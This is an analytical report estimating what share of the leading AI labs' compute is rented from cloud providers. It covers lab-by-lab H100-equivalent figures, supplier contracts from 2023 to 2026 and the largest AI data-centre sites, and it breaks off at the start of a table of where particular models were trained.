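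DeepMind's compute is spread over both halves. In the cloud half it serves business users of Gemini, for which Epoch AI assumes 35%, with a range from 20% to 60%. Business use of Gemini probably needed less than a million H100e, because Google seems to have sold less AI to businesses than either OpenAI or Anthropic, and Anthropic itself was probably serving all its customers with less than a million. The other half covers DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, along with Google's advertising, search, maps and other products. Here the assumption is 57%, with a range from 40% to 80%. DeepMind's overall part is then:

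0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.58 million H100e.

Alphabet's accounts give one reason to think that DeepMind gets a lot of the internal half. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 under a heading that mainly covers shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, about $8 billion of it on compute. Google's compute is also much cheaper, since it makes its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI tentatively infers from this that DeepMind used something like a million H100e for research.

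SemiAnalysis goes further and attributes about 40% of Google's entire compute to DeepMind's training. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because adding the compute that serves Gemini to consumers could bring the total above half, which would leave nothing for Google's other internal uses.

The AI lab's share of Meta's compute is hard to estimate because Meta also runs recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which 1.7 million was probably running. Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets about half, with a range from 33% to 80%, but calls this "pretty rough". In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that includes a lot of non-AI spending. If 70% of the capital spending went on AI, for instance, recommenders could have taken as little as 30% of the AI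 part without contradicting the statement. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. The lab's share may have grown since then, because later that year Meta hired heavily for it and Mark Zuckerberg promised it "industry-leading levels of compute".

Few of the chips Meta had agreed to rent seem to have arrived by December 2025. In CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, made up 65% of revenue, and no other customer made up more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta rented 91,000 H100e, with a one-in-four chance that it rented none.

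SpaceXAI's compute is better documented because most of it was at two sites, Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus 2, which together provided about 554,000 H100e. The model adds 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and cloud purchases combined. Some of that may be the Oracle cluster xAI rented, and some is probably in smaller data centers xAI owned.

### Calculating the rented share

These estimates are enough to calculate the rented share. The table's figures are in thousands of H100e. They use the announcement's medians for 2025 and for OpenAI in 2024, and the documentation's medians for the rest.

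| Lab | Used, end of 2024 | Rented | Used, end of 2025 | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 386 | 1,743 | 1,743 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 0 | 1,583 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 209 | 209 | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 0 | 996 | 91 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 34 | 615 | 61 |
| Total | 1,466 | 629 | 6,127 | 3,085 |
| Rented share | | 43% | | 50% |

Two simplifications slightly raise the rented share. The table counts all of SpaceXAI's compute outside Colossus as rented. If the company owned all of that compute, the 2025 share would be 49%. The table also treats OpenAI and Anthropic as owning nothing, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says only that they don't own "the vast majority" of what they use.

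The uncertainty about Google and Meta matters more. The next table shows how the 2025 share changes when some inputs change and the others stay at their medians.

| Change | Rented share, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| DeepMind and Meta both at the bottom of their intervals | 60% |
| DeepMind and Meta both at the top | 40% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic both at the bottom | 42% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic both at the top | 57% |
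| Include the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models | up to 54% |

Two estimates are unlikely to both be at the end of their intervals if their errors are unrelated. But the errors for DeepMind and Meta are partly related, because both depend on how long companies take to install chips. Combining all five intervals as if the errors were independent gives a range of roughly 42% to 59%, so 40–60% is a fair summary with or without that assumption.

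The rented share probably rose between 2024 and 2025, but the size of the increase, from 43% to 50% in these estimates, is uncertain. Rented compute grew 4.9-fold during 2025 and the labs' in-house compute grew 3.6-fold, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic expanded so quickly. But using the spending-based estimate for OpenAI would raise the 2024 share to 47%. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are also less reliable than those for 2025. Epoch AI calls its 2024 range for DeepMind "a fairly unprincipled guess", and it notes that SemiAnalysis attributes a surprisingly small part of Meta's compute that year to Meta's lab. If the two labs together had used 30% of their parents' running chips in 2024, instead of the 44% estimated here, the rented share would have been 50% in both years.

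The series can't reliably extend back to 2023, because Epoch AI models only OpenAI for that year. Anthropic's compute can be estimated from its spending, which was $433 million in 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If that spending grew steadily to $2.5 billion in 2024, it would have been running at about $0.9 billion a year at the end of 2023, enough to rent 35,000 H100e at $3 an hour each or 52,000 at $2. xAI probably added little because it was founded only in 2023.

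This gives about 150,000 H100e of rented compute at the end of 2023, mostly OpenAI's. No comparable figures exist for DeepMind or Meta. The rented share at the end of 2023 was about 30% if their combined compute doubled during 2024, and about 47% if it quadrupled. The available figures don't show whether renting became more or less common during 2024.

The 50% also describes only December 2025, before SpaceX started renting its chips to other labs.

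### What the labs use the compute for

The rented share includes compute for serving users as well as for research and training. Serving took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and less than half in 2024.

Anthropic spends less of its compute on serving. By Tom's Hardware's calculation from the S-1, serving paying customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. Free use of Claude took perhaps another 5–7%, leaving at least 51% in the first period and 66% in the second for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Serving's share fell because Anthropic's total compute bill nearly quadrupled and most of the increase went to research and training. Customers weren't using Claude less, since revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods.

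For a rule about training, the rented share of research and training compute would be more useful than the rented share of all compute, and it can be roughly estimated for three of the labs. Research and training used half of OpenAI's compute, or about 0.87 million H100e, and 51–66% of Anthropic's, or 0.61 to 0.79 million. DeepMind's research used about a million. On these estimates, the three labs rented 60–62% of their research and training compute, compared with 65% of their total compute. Leaving out serving therefore seems to lower the share by only a few percentage points, less than the uncertainty in DeepMind's figure alone.

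The split between training and serving can also change without new hardware. Anthropic says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can presumably move chips from serving to training when demand is low or a new model needs them. It probably has less freedom to move the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and Epoch AI includes them in the total because Anthropic pays for them.

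Epoch AI's figures leave out several developers. It started with the largest US developers because it knows them better. In principle, it would also count a developer as frontier if its models were competitive worldwide, even if it had much less compute, and it gives the leading Chinese labs as an example. The figures also omit the labs inside Microsoft and Amazon, and Epoch AI says it knows little about their size. These labs presumably use their parents' chips, so adding them would lower the rented share. Adding Chinese and smaller developers could raise or lower it, depending on how much they rent.

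### The labs' part of the world's AI compute

The September estimates support Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the labs' 6.1 million H100e were 38% of the 16 million running worldwide.

With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the five labs used about 5.6 million of them, or 47%, which is still just under half. The labs' total falls from 6.1 million because a longer delay also reduces the number of chips that Google and Meta had running, which lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab. Without that adjustment, the five labs' share would be slightly over half.

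Google's and Meta's recommenders probably use a good deal of the remaining compute. Other likely users are smaller language-model developers, companies that run openly available models such as DeepSeek's, and people working on AI for images, robotics or biology. The labs may take a larger share of the total, because OpenAI's fleet has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's compute about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and both kept growing at OpenAI's pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and two years of data are too few to establish a trend.

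The five labs rented about 3.1 million H100e of compute. That was 19% of the compute running worldwide, assuming a one-quarter delay before chips start running, or 26% assuming a two-quarter delay. Cloud companies' chips for outside customers were probably 40–65% of all chips sold. If those chips were as likely to be running as everyone else's, the labs used 30–50% of the clouds' rental compute with a one-quarter delay, or 40–65% with a two-quarter delay.

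## How the contracts changed, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, OpenAI rented its compute from Microsoft, Anthropic rented from Google and Amazon, and Google and Meta trained their models on their own chips. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had several more suppliers, SpaceX was renting xAI's chips to its competitors, and Google and Meta had also signed contracts to rent chips. Contracts and securities filings document these changes but mostly give sums of money instead of numbers of chips.

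The contracts also cover a lot of capacity that doesn't exist yet. Some capacity is already running, some is under contract for later delivery, and some appears only in forecasts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure contracts by November 2026. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, and at that rate the contracts would last almost 23 years.

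### OpenAI adds suppliers

OpenAI has rented compute throughout this period, but no longer from one company. The plan for Abilene, in which Oracle would sublease a cluster to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, looks like an intermediate stage, with a new supplier but Microsoft still renting the cluster on OpenAI's behalf. By 2026, OpenAI's main providers were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI also signed with Google in 2025 and had added Amazon by February 2026.

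OpenAI could already use the 1.9 GW it reported for the end of 2025, but the larger figures are plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. An internal forecast puts OpenAI's capacity at "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, more than six times the 2025 figure.

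OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft has also loosened. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of the revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, but a renegotiation in April 2026 ended these payments. This weakens the case for counting the chips that served those models as OpenAI's. Counting them that way could have raised the 2025 rented share to 54%.

OpenAI is developing its own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. A cloud company or a lender could buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI, so OpenAI might not own them.

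### Anthropic signs with almost everyone

Anthropic still relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025. It signed with Microsoft that November, but the minimum payments started only a year later. It added CoreWeave in April 2026 and SpaceX in May. The table shows the largest contracts in Anthropic's S-1. Most of the details come from Tom's Hardware. The minimum payment to Google comes from the amended filing of 2 November 2026, which raised it from $114.5 billion.

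| Supplier | Chips | Sum | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some running in 2026 | Only on default |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Payments depend on delivery |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
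| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale, a neocloud | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed targets or a serious breach |
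| Lambda, a neocloud | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After missed milestones or a serious breach; most of it also if Lambda can't lease a site in time |
| AMD | AMD | Probably over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

Adding up this column would mix minimums, ceilings and estimates. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums total $276.2 billion, or 31% of everything Anthropic has signed. The SpaceX figure is a ceiling, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic won't owe all of it if the agreements end early. Reuters reported on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, which covered at least $518 billion in commitments over a decade. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that or had to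 pay it regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

Nearly all of this dates from 2026. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It has since signed about $245 billion of new minimums, including leases. Anthropic signed its current Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026, so Forlini is probably mistaken in dating $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025.

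Delivery is much slower, with only $69.8 billion of the total, or 8%, falling due in the year after September 2026. In April, Amazon was aiming to bring 1 GW of Trainium chips online for Anthropic during 2026. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. It is unclear whether any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic, but Anthropic can cancel whatever Microsoft fails to deliver.

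### Leasing chips from a finance company

The S-1 describes five-year equipment leases, although Anthropic's $21 billion order for TPUs from Broadcom had looked like a move towards ownership. The order may have become part of these leases, or it may be separate.

Either way, Anthropic doesn't seem to have bought many chips by mid-2026. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If the $21 billion was for the roughly 600,000 TPUs that Broadcom planned to deliver in 2026, each cost about $35,000. At that price, $482 million would have paid for fewer than 14,000. By 30 June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

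The chips may instead belong to a company set up to lease them, as in a deal announced on 26 October 2026. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom will cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying, up to about $43 billion. The lenders might want this guarantee partly because TPUs suit fewer users than Nvidia GPUs do, so they would be harder to lease to someone else.

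Anthropic calls its wider plan for running its own data centers Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute from them. Anthropic expects this to make up a growing share of its compute investments. One motive is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. It warns in the S-1 that they could put their own needs first and learn about its business from the compute it orders.

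This still counts as renting, but it would give Anthropic more control than it has at Project Rainier. The chips may belong to a company that a lender set up and that has no part in running them, and the company managing the site doesn't have to be a cloud provider.

The Daily Upside reports that Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 GW of compute that Broadcom expects to sell by the start of 2028. That would be about 16 GW, more than 11 times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The Broadcom leases can't account for all of it, because if a gigawatt costs about $21 billion, as the earlier order suggests, 16 GW would cost $336 billion, roughly twice the rent Anthropic has agreed to pay. Google may be buying the remaining TPUs to rent to Anthropic, or Broadcom may be including sales it expects but hasn't made.

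### xAI becomes a landlord

xAI has been a tenant, an owner and a landlord within two years. It rented Oracle's chips for Grok 2 in 2024, built Colossus 1 the same year and trained Grok 4 on its own chips in 2025. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, and in May it began renting xAI's chips to Anthropic.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. Either company could cancel on 90 days' notice. These terms come from SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic got full access to Colossus 1 (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*) and part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the value over the full term at nearly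 $45 billion.

In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all, according to Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*. If SpaceX didn't deliver all the GPUs by the end of September, Google could end the contract, or take fewer and pay less. This contract also allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, names a third customer, Reflection AI, a smaller developer that reportedly pays $150 million a month.

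These prices are high. Google's comes to about $11.50 per GPU-hour. If the GPUs are GB200s, which count as 2.53 H100e each, that is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with about $1.70 for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The fee also covers other processors and memory, and customers presumably pay extra to be able to leave at short notice. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's original $1.25 billion a month would buy about 380,000 H100e. This is consistent with the capacity it was renting, which included Colossus 1, with 280,000 to 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2.

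The right to cancel also makes the headline sums less certain. Over their full terms, the May and June contracts with Anthropic and Google would bring SpaceX about $75 billion. But SiliconANGLE reported that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter included only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, presumably because SpaceX left out payments its customers could still avoid by canceling.

SpaceX has delivered quickly, though. Its cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, its whole AI division had revenue of about $7.6 billion, mostly from renting out compute. Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 GW of computing capacity on 30 September, up from 1.4 GW in June and 0.4 GW in June 2025.

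Anthropic kept adding to its contract, which by October had a ceiling of $120.5 billion. Payments were to reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. At the price Google pays, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e, and the GPUs Google rents would add almost 280,000. SpaceX is aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, which would bring its two Memphis sites to 1.7 million. On these assumptions, Anthropic and Google would be renting around 70% of the compute there. This rough estimate suggests that SpaceX could soon be renting out more of its compute than it uses for Grok.

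If the Colossus 1 lease had already been in force at the end of 2025, it alone would have raised the rented share of the five labs' compute from 50% to 55%. The rented part would have risen from 3.1 million to about 3.4 million H100e, while the total would have stayed at 6.1 million because the lease added no new chips.

### Google and Meta become tenants

Google's lease is small for a company of its size. If the GPUs are GB200s, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, compared with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025. The payments come to $11 billion a year, compared with the $180–190 billion that Google, as of April, planned to spend on capital investment in 2026.

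A Google Cloud spokesperson called the lease "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, the company's AI service for large businesses, which had sold better than expected. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* describes it as a tactical move. This is plausible because Google was still building data centers and had signed a contract it could leave within three months. The GPUs are for serving customers, so the lease isn't evidence that Google has started training Gemini on rented chips.

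Meta's change may be larger. It owned almost all of its compute until it signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, starting in late 2025. It has also signed with Nebius. By the end of 2025 it was probably renting 91,000 H100e, equal to only 9% of its AI lab's compute. Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more compute than it owns as the contracts take effect. This could raise the rented share noticeably in 2026, but it is unclear how much of the capacity will go to the AI lab.

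If Meta goes ahead with its plan to sell compute, some of its own chips could become available to rent. Meta would then be both a customer and a provider, as Google already is. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and rents GPUs from SpaceX, which also rents GPUs to Anthropic.

### Suppliers that depend on a few customers

SpaceX's filings show that it quickly came to depend on one lab for much of its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, an unnamed "Customer B", apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. In the third quarter the same customer provided 34.5%, and a source told Bloomberg that it was Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That share was about $5.0 billion, equal to two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. It averages $1.7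 billion a month, so Anthropic was already paying well above the original $1.25 billion a month.

CoreWeave depends on large customers too. In early 2026, its two largest provided 45% and 20% of its revenue.

Amazon's cloud business is much larger, but Anthropic's $110 billion minimum still equals about 19% of the $578 billion backlog Amazon reported at the end of September. A backlog is what customers have agreed to pay for services the company hasn't yet delivered, so Anthropic's share of current sales could be quite different.

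Several suppliers also help Anthropic pay. In 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of its shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if certain conditions are met. Amazon bought $5 billion and offered another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion for lease payments. If Anthropic's growth slowed, these companies could lose money on their investments or loans as well as in their role as suppliers.

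This means that some of the companies running a cloud check would have a lot to lose from refusing service. SpaceX would give up about a third of its revenue if it cut off Anthropic. The loss would vary greatly between suppliers, though. Google relies much less on its payments from Anthropic than CoreWeave does on its two largest customers.

### More renting, but with more control for the labs

The rented share of the frontier labs' compute has probably risen since the end of 2025. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all of their compute, at 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI interprets this as roughly four times as much compute, measured in H100e. If the other three labs tripled their compute, in line with Epoch AI's forecast for the world total, and still rented only 5% of it, the rented share would be about 57%. If all five labs grew fourfold, the share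 would stay at about 50%. New rentals by Google and Meta would raise either figure.

Ownership of compute hasn't declined in absolute terms. SpaceX put $16.4 billion into AI in the third quarter, and Google and Meta still own most of the compute they use. But owning many chips no longer stops a company from renting more, or from renting out its own to a competitor.

The trend could look different if Anthropic's leased TPUs counted as its own. Broadcom's planned deliveries for 2026 total about 1.4 million H100e. If they all arrived and counted as owned, the 57% in the example would fall to about 51%, nearly the same as the rented share a year earlier.

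## Which sites are large enough, and whose models are trained there

A lab can't train a frontier model on a million rented chips if they are spread over dozens of small data centers. Estimates for single sites show how concentrated the chips are, while fleet totals and contract sums don't. By the end of November 2026, the three largest known AI data centers each had over 800,000 H100 equivalents, several times what was needed to train Grok 4. OpenAI rents all of one, Anthropic rents all of another, and SpaceX rents out much of the third.

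Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. It counts neighbouring buildings, usually within about 10 km of each other, as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner. The list covers about 45% of the world's running AI compute (90% interval: 30% to 78%). Sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find, so the list is more complete for the large sites that matter for frontier training.

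### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Few owners publish the capacity of a site, so Epoch AI starts with satellite images. From above, an AI data center looks like a warehouse with three additions: rows of cooling units with fans on top, diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most informative, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type and size and the number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Then:

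IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which the model converts to 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

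Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips from the power, as it did for CoreWeave and OpenAI, often guessing the chip type from what the owner was buying three months earlier. Disclosed chip counts are more reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's prospectus describes clusters at Colossus 2 totaling about 440,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.11 million H100e at 2.53 H100e per chip.

Air quality permits also help in estimating a site's size. Owners usually need one because diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. But permits describe plans, which can change, and the backup generators at some of the largest sites can supply much less power than the site uses.

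Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 500,000 H100e could therefore easily have 360,000 or 700,000, even if Epoch AI is right about the type of chip. Larger mistakes are possible. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

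Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans. For Project Rainier's Indiana campus, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies partly on a rule of thumb that a building starts running about five months after its roof is finished. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings that Epoch AI had counted as running.

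It is hard to tell from satellite images whether a finished building contains running chips. An early version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed the campus in Abilene, Texas, at 500,000 H100e, next to an image from 24 March 2026 in which four buildings looked complete. But Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, which is only two buildings' worth, and Epoch AI cut the figure to 250,000. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now gives 255,000 for March and 509,000 for late May.

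Abilene is nonetheless one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW is IT power. In September 2026, Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, which is exactly six times Epoch AI's figure for IT power per building.

The estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio needed a similar correction. Epoch AI's data from mid-2026 put the site at about 760,000 H100e in late May. Meta houses some of its chips in weatherproof tents, and infrared drone video from the end of August showed heat coming from only four of the six tents in one group. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 H100e for May and 536,000 for the end of August.

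### The largest sites

Who owns the chips is usually clearer than who uses them, because labs and cloud companies keep many of their arrangements secret. Epoch AI therefore labels some users as only likely or possible. Its *Google Bristow* lists DeepMind as the user, while *Google New Albany* lists it as a possible user. *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists Anthropic as a possible user, and *Anthropic Lake Mariner* lists it as a likely one. *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, which cover Microsoft's two largest sites, list OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users. The users of Meta's sites are not in doubt, and *Meta Jeffersonville* lists Meta as both owner and user.

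The table shows the five largest sites and seven others with at least 200,000 H100e. "Shared" means the owner and at least one customer both use the site.

| Site | Thousand H100e | Date (2026) | Chip owner | User | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475 | November | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Shared |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019 | November | Oracle | OpenAI | Dedicated lease |
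| Project Rainier, Indiana | 818 | October | Amazon | Anthropic | Dedicated lease |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770 | November | Meta | Meta | In-house |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769 | July | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | Shared |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 446 | July | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | Shared |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | 324 | September | Google | DeepMind (possible) | In-house |
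| Lake Mariner, New York | 293 | October | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic (likely) | Dedicated lease |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 276 | June | SpaceX | Anthropic | Dedicated lease |
| Madison, Mississippi | 214 | July | Amazon | Anthropic (possible) | Dedicated lease |
| Google Bristow, Virginia | 210 | September | Google | DeepMind | In-house |
| Jeffersonville, Indiana | 203 | July | Meta | Meta | In-house |

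Prometheus's 770,000 is a projection that assumes two gas power plants opened on schedule. The figure for Abilene's last two buildings is also an estimate, because Oracle has confirmed only the first six, which total about 764,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November, behind Project Rainier, but it was at 1,246 MW by the end of the month.

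The table may also lack a large Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* put the site at 26,000 H100e in July but projected 763,000 by the end of September. If that expansion happened on time, Pryor would be roughly as large as Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta.

Many sites are large enough for the lower end of frontier training. In late May 2026, about 35 of the sites in Epoch AI's list had the 32,500 H100e needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, and every site in the table could handle a run the size of Grok 4. A run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the next step on the trend, would take about 800,000 H100e, which only Colossus 2, Abilene and Project Rainier have. In 8-bit arithmetic it would take half as many, and the other three of the six largest sites would also be large enough.

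A developer can also split a training run across sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between the Fairwater sites, meant to let them train a single model across several states. The two sites have about 1.2 million H100e in total, according to the table.

China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, about an eighteenth of Colossus 2. The site provides fewer than 500 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. Estimates for Chinese sites are also less stable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the figure for another Huawei site fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on a single day in November, after a revision to the chip types listed for it.

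### More leases than in-house sites

Five of the twelve sites are dedicated leases, with 2.6 million H100e in total; four are in-house, with 1.5 million; and three are shared, with 2.7 million. Epoch AI is sure of the tenant at only three of the five leased sites, but the other two, Lake Mariner and Madison, are fairly small.

The share of compute that is rented depends mostly on the shared sites. Judging from the prices Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay SpaceX, they may be renting nearly two-thirds of Colossus 2, assuming Google's chips are there. The Fairwater split is harder to estimate because Microsoft says the sites support OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistants, among other work, but doesn't give proportions. Across all twelve sites, the labs would be renting about 52% of the compute if OpenAI used none of Fairwater and about 70% if it used all of it.

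This range is probably too high, because a list of large sites leaves out much of Google's compute. In late May, Epoch AI's list included eleven other Google sites with between 47,000 and 220,000 H100e each, or about 1.1 million in total. Adding them lowers the range to 45–60%. Including smaller rented sites would raise it slightly. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* describes one with 171,000 H100e that Anthropic possibly uses. Some of the compute at Google's sites may also be rented, since Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and other customers. The result is close to the 50% estimated for the five labs at the end of 2025, but it is too imprecise to show whether renting has increased since then.

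On Epoch AI's figures, every site that has held the record for most compute since June 2025 has been rented at least in part, whereas developers used their own machines at the earlier record-holders. The record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when Google's Papillion site held it with about 80,000 H100e. xAI took it that September with Colossus 1, which it used itself at the time. Project Rainier took the lead in June 2025 with 300,000 H100e, lost it to Fairwater Atlanta in October and regained it in December. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data put Prometheus ahead twice in 2026, but its corrected figures for Prometheus are too low for that. Project Rainier therefore seems to have kept the lead until June 2026, when Colossus 2 passed a million H100e and Anthropic was due to start using it.

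This may change in 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 4.1 million H100e at Meta's Louisiana site early that year, all for Meta's own use. Fairwater Wisconsin, which Microsoft and OpenAI probably share, is on course to reach 4.5 million a few months later. Each would have more than twice the computing capacity planned at either Project Rainier or Colossus 2.

The hardware at a leased site also doesn't always belong to a cloud company. At the Lake Mariner site, the neocloud Fluidstack leases the buildings, but the TPUs apparently belong to a separate entity, AI XPV Platform. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data had listed Fluidstack as the owner. The Japanese investment group SoftBank is due to own the hardware at two of OpenAI's Stargate sites, in Texas and Ohio, while Oracle will own it at the other US Stargate sites.

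For some sites, even the owner of the chips is unclear. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100e in early 2026, roughly as many as Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's mid-2026 data included no owner or user for its chips.

### Where particular models were trained

A site's capacity doesn't show how many of its chips are used for training. *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (Converge Digest, 2025) described nearly 500,000 chips in Indiana as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's Claude models. But *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that most of Project Rainier's chips, then a million across three states, were running finished models rather than training new ones.

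Records of individual training runs would settle the matter, but developers have published less about them over time. The table covers ten models.

| Model | Machines used for training | Owner of the chips | Rented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Number not disclosed | Microsoft | Yes |
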